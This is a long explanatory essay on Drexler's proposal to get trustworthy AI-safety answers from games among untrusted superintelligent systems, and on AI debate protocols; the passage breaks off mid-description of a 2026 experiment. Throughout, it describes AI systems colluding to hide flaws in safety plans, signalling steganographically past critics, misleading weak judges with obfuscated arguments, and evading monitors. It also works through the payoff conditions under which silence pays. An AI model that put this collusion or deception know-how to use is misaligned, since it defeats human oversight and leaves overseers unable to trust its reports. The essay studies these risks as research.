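# Multilateral games among untrusted superintelligent systems as a source of trustworthy answers about AI agency

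## Drexler's question and the ideas needed to follow it

In a multilateral game among untrusted AI systems, several systems answer a question, or attack and defend one another's answers, under fixed rules, and each system's reward depends on what the others do. The game is meant to produce a trustworthy answer, which people have good reason to believe even though they trust none of the systems behind it. Similarly, a judge who trusts neither lawyer can still learn a good deal from hearing both. It is an open problem in AI safety whether this would work with systems far more capable than the people questioning them. Nobody has yet run such a game with superintelligent systems, so the evidence consists of theorems, experiments on weaker models, and arguments, which deserve very different amounts of confidence.

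The question comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, who published it in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Among the open questions in section 4.1, he asked whether people could "structure multilateral games among untrusted superintelligent systems" and so "obtain trustworthy solutions to problems of strong AI agency". An untrusted system here is one that may give false or slanted answers to serve its own aims. Drexler uses "superintelligent" to mean having a superhuman ability to learn and the superhuman skills that result, which does not imply that a given system is good at everything.

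Drexler does not answer the question there. Most of the report is about a different way to get use out of dangerous systems, by keeping them ignorant. An AI would build the most compact system that can still learn (MDL stands for minimum description length), and people would then teach each copy one specialty and little else. A copy that specializes in hypersonic aircraft, for example, doesn't need to know about politics. When FHI announced the report, it added that the range of safe applications remained an open question. The question about games seems to lie near the edge of that range or outside it, because a system that explains how people can keep a powerful agent in check probably has to know a lot about agents, people and institutions, which is the sort of knowledge Drexler wanted to withhold from his specialists.

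The idea of the games is older than the ideas in the 2015 report. In a historical note, Drexler recalls that around 1990 he outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee at MIT, and that the report's ideas emerged as subgoals of those strategies. According to a footnote in Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Minsky urged him to publish the idea that people can get trustworthy answers to safety questions by engineering checks and balances among diverse AI systems that are untrustworthy but do not cooperate with one another. Drexler procrastinated, for decades by his account in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*. His long report of the same name (2019) finally set out six conditions that he expects to disrupt collusion.

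### The situation he assumed

Drexler deliberately assumed a bad case. In this scenario, AI has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended, recursive improvement, meaning that AI systems can build systems more capable than themselves, which can then do the same. The content and workings of these systems are effectively opaque, but commercial and other pressures ensure that they are widely used. Nobody has a fully adequate solution ready for the problems of superintelligent agency.

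Each assumption rules out an easier alternative. If people could read a system's workings, they could look for dishonesty directly instead of guessing at it from the answers. Without the pressure to use the systems, people could leave them switched off until the theory caught up. If a full solution existed, people could build a system they trust and ask that one. Rapid improvement makes the systems capable enough for their answers to be worth having, but it presumably leaves little time to get those answers by ordinary research.

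Drexler called his measures transitional. They might gain time, allow experiments and, "perhaps crucially", let people apply superintelligent problem-solving to managing superintelligence. That last benefit sounds circular, since it means taking safety advice from the same kind of system that makes people worry about safety.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed a related case, the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, explains that an oracle may be a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only through its answers, and that even an oracle whose goals differ from its users' might be useful. But even if a perfect box blocked every other way of acting, an oracle could still use its answers to persuade or mislead people, or give them a design with a hidden fault. The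 games would have to guard against this.

### Strong AI agency, and who has a stake in it

In the 2018 talk, Drexler gives a working definition of an agent as a system best thought of as directed toward goals, which does some kind of planning and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars meet this definition. A translation system only turns input text into output text without pursuing a goal, so it isn't an agent, even if it has thorough knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives and translates better than any person.

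The danger comes from systems with much more agency than self-driving cars. Drexler describes a path to unsafe agents in which a superintelligent system gains broad knowledge of the world, develops explicit long-range goals, forms plans of global scope and finds effective means to carry them out. Strong AI agency therefore means pursuing long-range goals in the world with great competence, and the "problem" of strong AI agency is how to keep such systems safe. Exactly where agency becomes dangerous is another of the report's open questions.

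People with access to superintelligent advice might ask things like these:

- An agent trained by this method will run a country's power grid for ten years. Will it still accept an order to shut down if shutting down defeats its goal?
- What test would separate an agent that shares its operators' aims from one that acts the part while they watch?
- Does this monitoring program contain a gap that an agent could slip through?

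AI systems already take part in research on questions of this kind. The three questions differ in how easily people can check the answers. An ordinary engineer can usually confirm a gap in a program once somebody has pointed it out, but confirming that there is no gap is much harder. The forecast about the power grid is even harder to check, because the direct check takes ten years and may come too late.

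All three differ from a problem in arithmetic because the answer may matter to whoever gives it. A system that factors a large number apparently has nothing to gain from a wrong result, and multiplying the factors would expose the error. But if people ask a system with long-range goals how to restrain such systems, the answer bears on its own prospects. A subtly flawed safety plan, if adopted, could leave the system free to do as it likes.

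A worse problem is that the other systems in the game may also stand to gain from the same broken plan. The players' outside stake is what they would gain from successful collusion beyond the game's own rewards. Much of the disagreement over Drexler's question is about how large that stake is and whether the players share it.

None of this shows that question-answering systems will have such goals. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler treats the systems as actors that could in principle deceive and collude, much as an auditor checks for fraud without assuming it has occurred.

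### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The players in these games are the AI systems that take part. The judge is the person, program or weaker AI that decides the outcome. A strategy is a rule for what a player does in every situation that can arise, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Players who change their strategies together may still all gain.

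In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Such games look attractive for questioning untrusted systems because the two opponents cannot both gain by cooperating. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game is also guaranteed a minimum payoff, even if the opponent departs from the equilibrium, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

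But the game has to be zero-sum in everything the players care about, and the official rewards may not include all of it. Suppose the judge of an argument gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. If both players also gain an amount *g* whenever the judge accepts a particular false answer, their payoffs are then 1 + *g* and −1 + *g*, which add up to 2*g*. This gives them a reason to cooperate, even though the official rewards still sum to zero.

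The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game that is not zero-sum. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police are holding two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on firearms charges.

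The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* scores the four results with a common set of numbers, 5, 3, 1 and 0, where more is better. The same game can arise between two AI systems that have examined the same safety plan and both found a serious flaw in it. People question them in isolation, so they cannot exchange messages during the questioning. Each system can stay silent about the flaw or report it. If both stay silent, the plan gets two clean reviews and each system earns 3. If only one reports the flaw, it earns 5, and the other earns 0 because its silence is exposed. If both report it, each earns 1.

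| Payoffs (A, B) | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A reports** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 for silence and 5 for reporting. If B reports, A gets 0 for silence and 1 for reporting. A does better by reporting in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both report, which is the game's only equilibrium. Each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed silent.

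As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument works even if each player knows only its own payoffs; A does not have to predict B, or even assume that B is rational. The exact payoffs do not matter either, as long as their order stays the same.

The judge must be able to tell a real flaw from an invented one once a system has pointed to it. If a system earned 5 for reporting any flaw, real or invented, the same reasoning would lead both systems to report flaws in sound plans.

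### Why mutual cooperation is the failure

Most work on the prisoner's dilemma is written from the prisoners' point of view, with mutual silence as the "cooperative" outcome, and many contemporary theorists look for conditions under which players would or should reach it. In Drexler's setting, people are in the prosecutor's position. The systems' best joint outcome, 3 each, leaves the flaw in the plan, and people want the outcome with the lowest joint payoff. A method that helps the players cooperate is therefore a way for the questioning to go wrong.

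Repetition is one such method. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, to see whether people would arrive at the equilibrium. The two players did not simply defect throughout. Nash, commenting on a draft of the results, pointed out that this was no evidence against defecting in a single round. He also described a strategy, now called GRIM, in which a player stays silent until the other player reports, and from then on always reports. This strategy is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

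Let *d* be the probability, after each round, that another round follows. With the payoffs in the table, two systems that both play GRIM can each expect a total of 3 / (1 − *d*). If one instead reports in the first round, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Silence does at least as well when *d* is one half or more. Two systems can therefore sustain silence without exchanging messages if they always see at least an even chance of another round, each learns what the other did, and each expects the other to play GRIM.

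An outside stake can have the same effect in a single round. Suppose each system gains an extra *g* if the flaw survives, which happens only if both stay silent. Mutual silence then gives each system 3 + *g*, while a system that reports alone still gets 5. If *g* is greater than 2, a system that expects its partner to stay silent does better by staying silent too. Mutual reporting remains an equilibrium, because a system that stays silent while the other reports gets 0 instead of 1. So the game has two equilibria, and which one the systems reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

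The questioner can respond by raising the reward for a lone report above 3 + *g*. That seems workable if *g* is modest. If *g* is something like lasting freedom from human control, it is unclear what larger reward anyone could offer.

In a game of this kind, players collude when they coordinate on an outcome that serves them and defeats the purpose of the game. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Classic definitions cover secretive cooperation at a third party's expense, usually between rivals who must first overcome their reasons to compete. Hammond and colleagues also count cases where the systems' interests align from the start, as they could if the systems shared a stake in something outside the game.

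Even systems without much intelligence can also collude without plotting to. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted their prices to collude. They note that developers need not intend this, since a system can learn that colluding is profitable.

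An economist who suspects petrol sellers of colluding can compare their margins before and after the suspected collusion began. When two AI systems both call a safety plan sound, the plan may be sound, or the systems may be hiding a flaw together. A judge who cannot find the flaw unaided has no similar comparison to make, because the two answers are the same in either case.

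## Checks and balances among question-answering systems: Drexler's proposal

Drexler's proposal focuses on the conditions under which people question the systems, because people cannot detect a flaw that the systems are hiding together from the answers alone. If many different systems would have to stay silent to hide a flaw in a plan, and any one of them would gain by revealing it, their agreement is some evidence that the plan has no flaw.

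In section 20 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent oracles. He assumes that developers can build systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level and can control what information reaches those systems. Since the systems may not be honest, he looks for trustworthiness in the arrangement as a whole.

The 2019 version lists five conditions that help collusion and five that hinder it. Drexler added a sixth pair, about communication, when he reissued the argument in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* keeps all six pairs. He matches each condition that hinders collusion with a design choice that he thinks engineers would often make anyway.

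| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of players** | Few | Many | Several systems propose competing answers |
| **Effect of a defector** | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete | Diverse critics, any one of which might expose a deception |
| **Likeness** | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Separate proposers and critics |
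| **Communication** | Any pair can exchange messages | Few, limited channels | Sparse, planned links between components |
| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single moves, little visible | Fixed models that start each problem afresh |
| **Shared knowledge** | Everyone knows the circumstances above | Players lack shared knowledge of what matters strategically | Each system learns only what its task needs |

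Drexler describes each condition in one line, without a calculation or an experiment, and claims only that it tends to help or hinder. Simple arithmetic shows how much each condition might contribute, and that several do little alone.

### How many players, and how many must go along

Suppose each player has a 90% chance of joining a conspiracy (an invented figure), and the conspiracy fails unless everyone joins. If the players' dispositions are independent, the chance that all of them join is about 35% with ten players (0.9^10) and about 0.5% with fifty (0.9^50). So people could in principle build a fairly reliable check from systems that are each very likely to betray them.

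This only works because one defector ruins the conspiracy. If the judge goes by majority vote instead, six colluders out of ten are enough, and the probability of getting at least six is about 0.998. Adding more players of this kind makes a colluding majority even more likely, and with fifty it is practically certain.

The same distinction probably explains one of the disagreements that followed the 2022 version. A reader pointed out that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied, in a comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that deliberate diversity could make them almost certain to fail among AI systems. Both can be right, because extra members help a coup reach the critical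 mass it needs but make it harder to keep a secret that any member can usefully betray.

Letting a single critic block a plan can block sound plans too, though. If each of fifty honest critics independently objects to a sound plan 5% of the time, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The judge therefore has to examine objections rather than count them, and the arrangement works best for flaws that are easy to confirm once pointed out.

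The figure of 0.9 also treats joining as a fixed habit, but a capable player would presumably work out what the others are likely to do. The earlier payoffs for the flawed safety plan can be extended to any number of players. If all stay silent, each gets 3 plus the outside stake *g*. A lone reporter gets 5, and if several players report, each of them gets 1. A player who stays silent while somebody else reports gets 0. If *p* is the probability that all the others stay silent, silence is worth *p*(3 + *g*) on average and reporting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), so silence has the higher average payoff only when *g* is greater than 1 + 1/*p*.

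The larger the group, the larger the stake has to be before silence is worth the risk. With one partner who is 90% likely to stay silent, the stake has to exceed about 2.1. With nine such partners acting independently, it has to exceed 3.6, and with forty-nine, about 176. But 176 is only about 35 times the reward for a lone report, and a system might value lasting freedom from human control at more than that. If the players are confident that the others will stay silent, *p* stays close to 1 however many there are, and the threshold is about 2.

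### Copies, and systems that are nearly copies

If the players' dispositions are perfectly correlated, the chance that everyone goes along is 0.9 whether there are two players or two thousand. Real groups presumably fall somewhere between perfect correlation and independence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some common cause makes all the players decide alike, and that otherwise they decide independently. Fifty players then all go along with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.005, or about 0.18, and adding more players cannot bring it below 0.18. Past a certain group size, making the players less alike lowers this probability more than adding players does.

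Adam Jermyn, one of the readers who objected in 2022, raised the extreme case of copies of one system, which have no reason to betray each other if each treats its choice as the choice of all the copies. He thought this kind of collusion was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it, though he wanted to see work on systems that treat a copy as a stranger.

Drexler largely granted the point about copies, which "collude" in a trivial sense whenever they give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and which might also give different answers that support one another. For some purposes, he said, people must count any number of copies as a single source of information. He added that many roles, such as proposer and critic, call for systems that are not copies, and that plans which trust one well-aligned system, or a group of its copies, seem strictly riskier than his own. That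 comparison seems fair, but it leaves open where enough dissimilar systems would come from. Different companies train their models on much the same text, and researchers have found that those models make many of the same mistakes.

Vladimir Nesov, another reader, suggested that prompts could supply some of the variety, since instances of one model can behave very differently under different instructions. Drexler liked the idea of prompting a model to simulate diverse, short-lived agents. It isn't clear that this would make the agents' goals less correlated. Two prompts can produce a cautious accountant and a reckless inventor from the same network, but both might still share a goal the network acquired in training.

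The same worry applies to systems with opposed objectives. A critic rewarded for finding faults in a proposer's plan has a reason to report them that a second proposer lacks. But developers set only the rewards inside the game, and the proposer and critic may still share an interest outside it.

### Messages and silence

Limits on communication hinder collusion because systems that collude to deceive usually have to agree on the same false answer. If three isolated systems each pick at random from ten equally suitable false answers, the chance that all three match is one in a hundred. A shared clock would help the systems time their moves, but Drexler notes that developers can withhold that too.

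Isolating the players does more to prevent elaborate deceptions than to prevent silence about a flaw. There is only one way to stay silent, so the players don't need to agree on a story.

Jermyn doubted that people could meaningfully constrain communication between models that interact over the internet, and he expected developers to deploy many models there because of the economic value. Drexler answered that this shows only that one of the six mechanisms might fail for some channels, given flawed security. Developers could run the systems that answer safety questions offline, separately from the ones that sell things online.

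Even an offline arrangement deliberately includes some communication channels, because critics have to read proposals. A proposal can hide a signal inside ordinary-looking text, a technique known as steganography. Drexler thought that tasks requiring communication between distinct components tend to expose information, which people might exploit. He described how to train systems against steganography as an interesting question. Elsewhere in the collected replies, he agreed that humans can't necessarily interpret messages written in human language, and he thought it unwise to rely on other AI systems to explain them.

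### Repetition and memory

In repeated play, the GRIM strategy can sustain silence through the threat of retaliation. To see how the required patience depends on the payoffs, write *T* for the payoff of a lone reporter, *R* for each player's payoff when both stay silent, and *P* for each player's payoff when both report. If *d* is the chance of another round, silence does at least as well as reporting when

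*R* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*),

which rearranges to *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*). With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this gives 2/4, the threshold of 0.5. If people raise the reward for a lone report to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9, about 0.78. An outside stake worth 1 to each player in every silent round lowers it to 0.25.

Retaliation also requires a player to learn of its partner's report. Suppose this happens with probability *m*. A single report gains the reporter 2 at once (5 instead of 3) but, if the partner finds out, loses it 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Those later losses add up to 2*d* / (1 − *d*) on average, so silence is at least as good as reporting when *m* times that amount is at least 2, or *d* ≥ 1 / (1 + *m*). The threshold is 0.5 if players notice every report and 0.8 if they notice one in four. If they notice none, silence cannot be sustained,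 however patient the players are.

Drexler's design choice pushes both *d* and *m* toward zero. Developers apply a fixed model to a series of problems without letting it carry anything over, so each decision is a single move made without knowledge of the past. As Drexler observed in 2015, engineers have an ordinary reason to do this, because a system that begins each task in the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

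However, players could still regain memory in other ways. If the next problem comes with a file of earlier answers, a player can look up who reported last time. A model may also have learned to keep quiet by playing against others many thousands of times in training, before it was frozen, and it would then keep that habit after every restart. Even without memory, a large enough outside stake can make silence an equilibrium in a single round.

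### Limiting what the players know

The last condition concerns common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A system that has found a flaw and wants to hide it must guess whether other reviewers exist, what they have seen, and whether they also want the flaw to remain. If it has seen only one component of the plan, it may have little evidence for these guesses. It may not even know whether people planted the flaw as a test.

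Drexler's 2015 report describes tools that could produce this sort of ignorance. The first is distillation, in which an AI system builds the most compact system that still passes tests of how well it learns from a suitable course of lessons. The process tends to leave out anything the learner does not need, because including it would make the learner larger. Vocabulary, for example, takes up a lot of room, and a teacher can supply it later. Once it is left out, the system cannot guess it, because logic alone does not determine which language the system will encounter. Plans aimed at the outside world should drop out as well, since a specific plan has to contain many particular facts.

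A hostile system might hide its plans inside structures that the task needs. Drexler replies that the process can replace those structures with fresh, compact ones that do the same job, and that people can discard a needlessly complex structure without understanding it. This reply seems weak for the basic version of the method, in which the initial system distills itself, because a system with plans to hide would also be in charge of removing them. To address worries of this sort, Drexler proposes going back to a checkpoint, a stored copy of an earlier, unproblematic state, and adding distillation steps from there. This works only if the ability to improve AI systems arrives before the dangerous kind of agency, or if developers can redo the work in that order, and he states this condition as an assumption.

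After distillation, developers meter each system's knowledge by controlling and recording what it learns. They then restart the system from a checkpoint after each task, so that it keeps nothing it learned about the world from the task. A second distillation after the metered learning can remove the system's ability to learn. Drexler admits that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system might infer from everyday knowledge of the world.

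He also concedes that these techniques "cannot ensure safety" on their own, because someone could assemble harmless specialists into a system with unconstrained abilities. He asks which control measures fail independently and which share a failure mode. The arithmetic is the same as for the players. If three measures each fail one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand if they are independent, but one time in ten if a single fault defeats them all.

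Current practice does the opposite. Jermyn pointed out that some of the most powerful models are trained on much of the text ever written, and so share a great deal of knowledge (presumably including essays about how AI systems might collude). Drexler replied that for some tasks this one mechanism would then contribute nothing, leaving the others.

By 2019 Drexler had loosened the requirement, arguing in the section after the one on collusion that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still perform a bounded task safely, as a translation system does. He leaves open how many tasks are like this. Judging a plan to restrain AI agents may not be one of them, because a false verdict could change what the judging system is later free to do, whereas a translation system gains nothing by mistranslating a chemistry book.

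### Proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing

Drexler later built these ideas into a scheme for carrying out large projects. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) contrasts a single agent that holds its own goals, makes its own plans and acts on them with an "open agency", in which separate systems fill separate roles. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes four such roles. Generative models compete to propose and criticize plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems. Specialized agents then execute the chosen plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule, while other systems oversee the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

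A plan that secretly served the system that wrote it would have to get past the critics and the people who choose among plans, and then other systems would have to carry it out. Because those systems need a written plan they can act on, people have something to inspect, even if they can't always follow it. Drexler suggests treating a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

Drexler expects people to want to keep the choice for themselves. In the 2018 talk, he gave the deliberately uncomfortable example of a commander who plans a military operation with superintelligent help. The commander would want to see several good plans that weigh the effect on opposing forces, civilian deaths and international opinion differently, rather than have a system guess which trade-off is acceptable.

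The roles divide only the labor, and Drexler stresses that any or all of them could go to large, arbitrarily capable models. This answers an objection raised in later discussions, that splitting intelligence into services either loses what makes it powerful or leaves one service powerful enough to raise the whole safety problem again. Drexler replied that the argument about collusion never assumed limits on the systems' intelligence. But the roles give no protection by themselves, because if one model proposes, criticizes and oversees, the arrangement again consists of copies of the same model.

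A reader of *The Open Agency Model* argued that even if every component behaves roughly as people intend, each may benefit from a larger budget, so the whole organization can drift toward larger budgets without any conspiracy. The reader also doubted that such an organization could act fast enough to stop a hostile AI system.

In a more recent synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler addresses the worry about collusion in a single paragraph. He argues that practical architectures naturally contain competitors, critics and monitors, which developers optimize for their roles, not for the survival or power of a "self". He concludes that the structure is robust and no component is critical. That seems right about the critics, if one honest critic is enough, but less so about a system that summarizes their reports for busy people, because that system could deceive readers without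 help from the others.

### What an existence argument can establish

Drexler set out to refute the claim that a group of superintelligent systems will inevitably collude, however people arrange them. Because this claim covers every arrangement, a single one in which the systems don't collude would refute it. In his exchange with readers, Drexler therefore did not accept responses of the form "I can think of something similar that won't work" as counterarguments.

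Drexler is right about the logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligences would coordinate on whatever outcome suits them better, granted in the same discussion that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector. He added that getting anything useful for humanity out of the defection was a separate set of problems.

But it is easy to show that some systems won't collude. Two systems that can only multiply will never conspire, but they can't answer questions about AI agency either. People need an arrangement that answers their questions, and they have to be able to tell it apart from a similar one in which the players collude. Collusion has to fail for every strategy the players might find, including strategies the designers did not think of. The argument that such an arrangement exists therefore includes a universal claim, and a list of conditions that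 tend to hinder collusion isn't enough to establish it. An example of a similar arrangement that fails is relevant because the designers may have built that one by mistake.

Jermyn called Drexler's standard somewhat unhelpful for a related reason. Researchers need to know how likely each approach is to succeed so they can choose which to pursue. Drexler agreed that people must weigh such considerations, but he thought his approach complemented efforts to make individual systems trustworthy.

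Part of the dispute is about who has to prove what. Drexler cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had remarked that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions." It's reasonable to ask anyone who dismisses the whole approach for a strong argument that collusion is inevitable, and Drexler's conditions show that there is room for doubt. But someone who wants to act on the systems' answers needs a strong argument that they won't collude. Drexler's summary, that there is "no obstacle" to applying such systems to AI safety, requires that second argument, while his reasoning mostly supports doubt that collusion is inevitable.

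In a footnote, Drexler considers the worst case, in which superintelligent systems, even almost isolated ones, infer that others like themselves exist and reason in a way that leads them all to collude. He answers that systems this capable would also infer the existence of superintelligent systems unlike themselves, some of them adversarial judges and competitors, and would correctly recognize that collusion is risky or infeasible. With this answer he gives up some of his own protections, because systems that can infer this much no longer lack knowledge of their circumstances and may not need messages to coordinate. Preventing collusion then depends almost entirely on whether the unlike systems really have different goals.

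## Debate: two systems argue before a weaker judge

Drexler's arrangement depends on finding systems whose goals really differ. Debate tries to create that difference through rewards, by having two systems argue before a judge in a game only one can win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

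### How a debate runs

People ask both systems a question, and each gives an answer. The systems then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks as winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. Both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

The example in the 2018 paper is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, without comparing every possible destination.

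The complete case for either answer would be a huge tree of points and replies. A debate follows one branch. If both debaters are strong and choose every turn carefully, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur watching two Go professionals can learn who is probably better by counting the final score, without understanding the moves. For this to work, a debater can't change its case halfway. If Alice argues for Alaska, then answers the point about Bali by proposing Hawaii, she has conceded that Alaska was the wrong answer, and she loses.

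The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. If the claim is true, systems trained by debating each other should become more honest, because lying would lose them debates. After training, people could ask for an answer without holding a debate.

In a first test, the judge was a small neural network that had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it was right 88.9% of the time if the program arguing for a false digit had to name that digit at the start, and 74.4% if that program could adapt its answer during the game.

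### What the complexity theorem proves

To find out which further problems debate could in principle let a judge settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P. If one system gives it a solution to check, it can also settle the problems in NP, such as whether a set of exams fits into a timetable without clashes.

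The judge can settle still harder problems when a second system attacks the first one's solution. The first system then wins only if there is a statement it can make that survives every reply. Each additional turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, optimal debate solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. The proof is short because, by a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as a condition that alternates between "there is" and "for every" and ends with a step that a polynomial-time program can check.

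Counting primes shows how debate reduces the judge's work. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks how many of them lie below 500,000. Whatever she answers, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each step, then tests one number for primality instead of a million.

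The proof assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power, always play the best move, and care only about winning, and a judge who never errs on the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. But it does suggest that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor.

The halving trick also works for a simulation, because Bob can ask for the state at the halfway point and attack whichever half is wrong. But it works only if the simulated process involves no randomness. If each step is partly random, Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the whole course of events is extremely improbable. This restriction matters a good deal for questions about AI agents. For example, forecasting whether an agent will still accept a shutdown order after ten years of running a power grid means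 simulating a process that is partly random. The 2018 paper leaves the problem open.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a liar can exploit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts that each one contains no factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her assertions is false. But to identify the false one he would have to find a factor, which is so hard that a widely used encryption system relies on that difficulty for its security.

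Bob can only guess which interval hides the smallest factor. If Alice makes ten intervals each time, his chance of following it through six rounds is one in a million. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she can win the debate without knowing.

This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments. It directly undermines the claim about lies, because here a debater can lie easily, and even an opponent who recognizes the lie finds it practically impossible to refute. A long, plausible safety case for an AI agent could hide a flaw in the same way.

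One earlier remedy made the debaters write out the entire argument in a form people can judge, which gives up the main advantage of debating a single branch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the error. In their protocol, a prover states an answer and breaks it into subclaims, and an estimator only says how probable each claim is. In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, breaks the claim down, and picks one of the new subclaims to pursue. If the prover called the direction correctly, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same number. In the early rounds, the error is an inconsistency between the estimator's probability for a claim and its probabilities for the parts. In the last round, people judge a small claim directly.

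The prover can gain only if it knows where the estimator is wrong. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover gains almost nothing from creating this confusion, because whichever subclaim it picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator is off by at most 0.01.

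The main theorem guarantees an honest prover a minimum average reward against any estimator, provided the prover can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. It also shows that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator, with not much more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its share of correct answers warrants.

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict can flip only if at least a quarter of those favorable studies are wrong. The chance of a wrong conclusion is then at most four times the chance that any one study is wrong, so the argument has a stability constant of 4. A proof with a hundred necessary steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never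 coincide, the conclusion is certain to fail, so the constant is 100.

Many arguments that an AI agent is safe are presumably more like the proof than the drug studies, because they have to rule out every route to disaster. Under the protocol, a dishonest prover still can't exploit such arguments, but an honest prover also loses unless it can find a more redundant way to make its case.

The guarantee of comparable effort also needs qualification. With a stability constant of 4 and three levels of breakdown below the original question, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4⁴, or 1/256. The estimator's errors must be small compared with that reward, and the effort required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. It also grows by a factor of eight for every extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly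 for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors found it and fixed it by redefining stability. Experts can miss a flaw in a proof of this kind even when nobody is trying to hide it.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Some of the first debate experiments with language models had promising results. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2024 experiment in which a team at Anthropic had two models argue about a science fiction story. Non-expert judges answered 76% of the questions correctly when the debaters had learned to be persuasive, compared with 54% without a debate. However, debaters who know the text can help such a judge just by supplying facts, while a judge of an AI safety plan may have the whole plan and still be unable to tell whether it works.

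Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this harder case. A strong model solved a problem, and the same model then, as critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only from the solver, an arrangement known as consultancy. The score averages how well the judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

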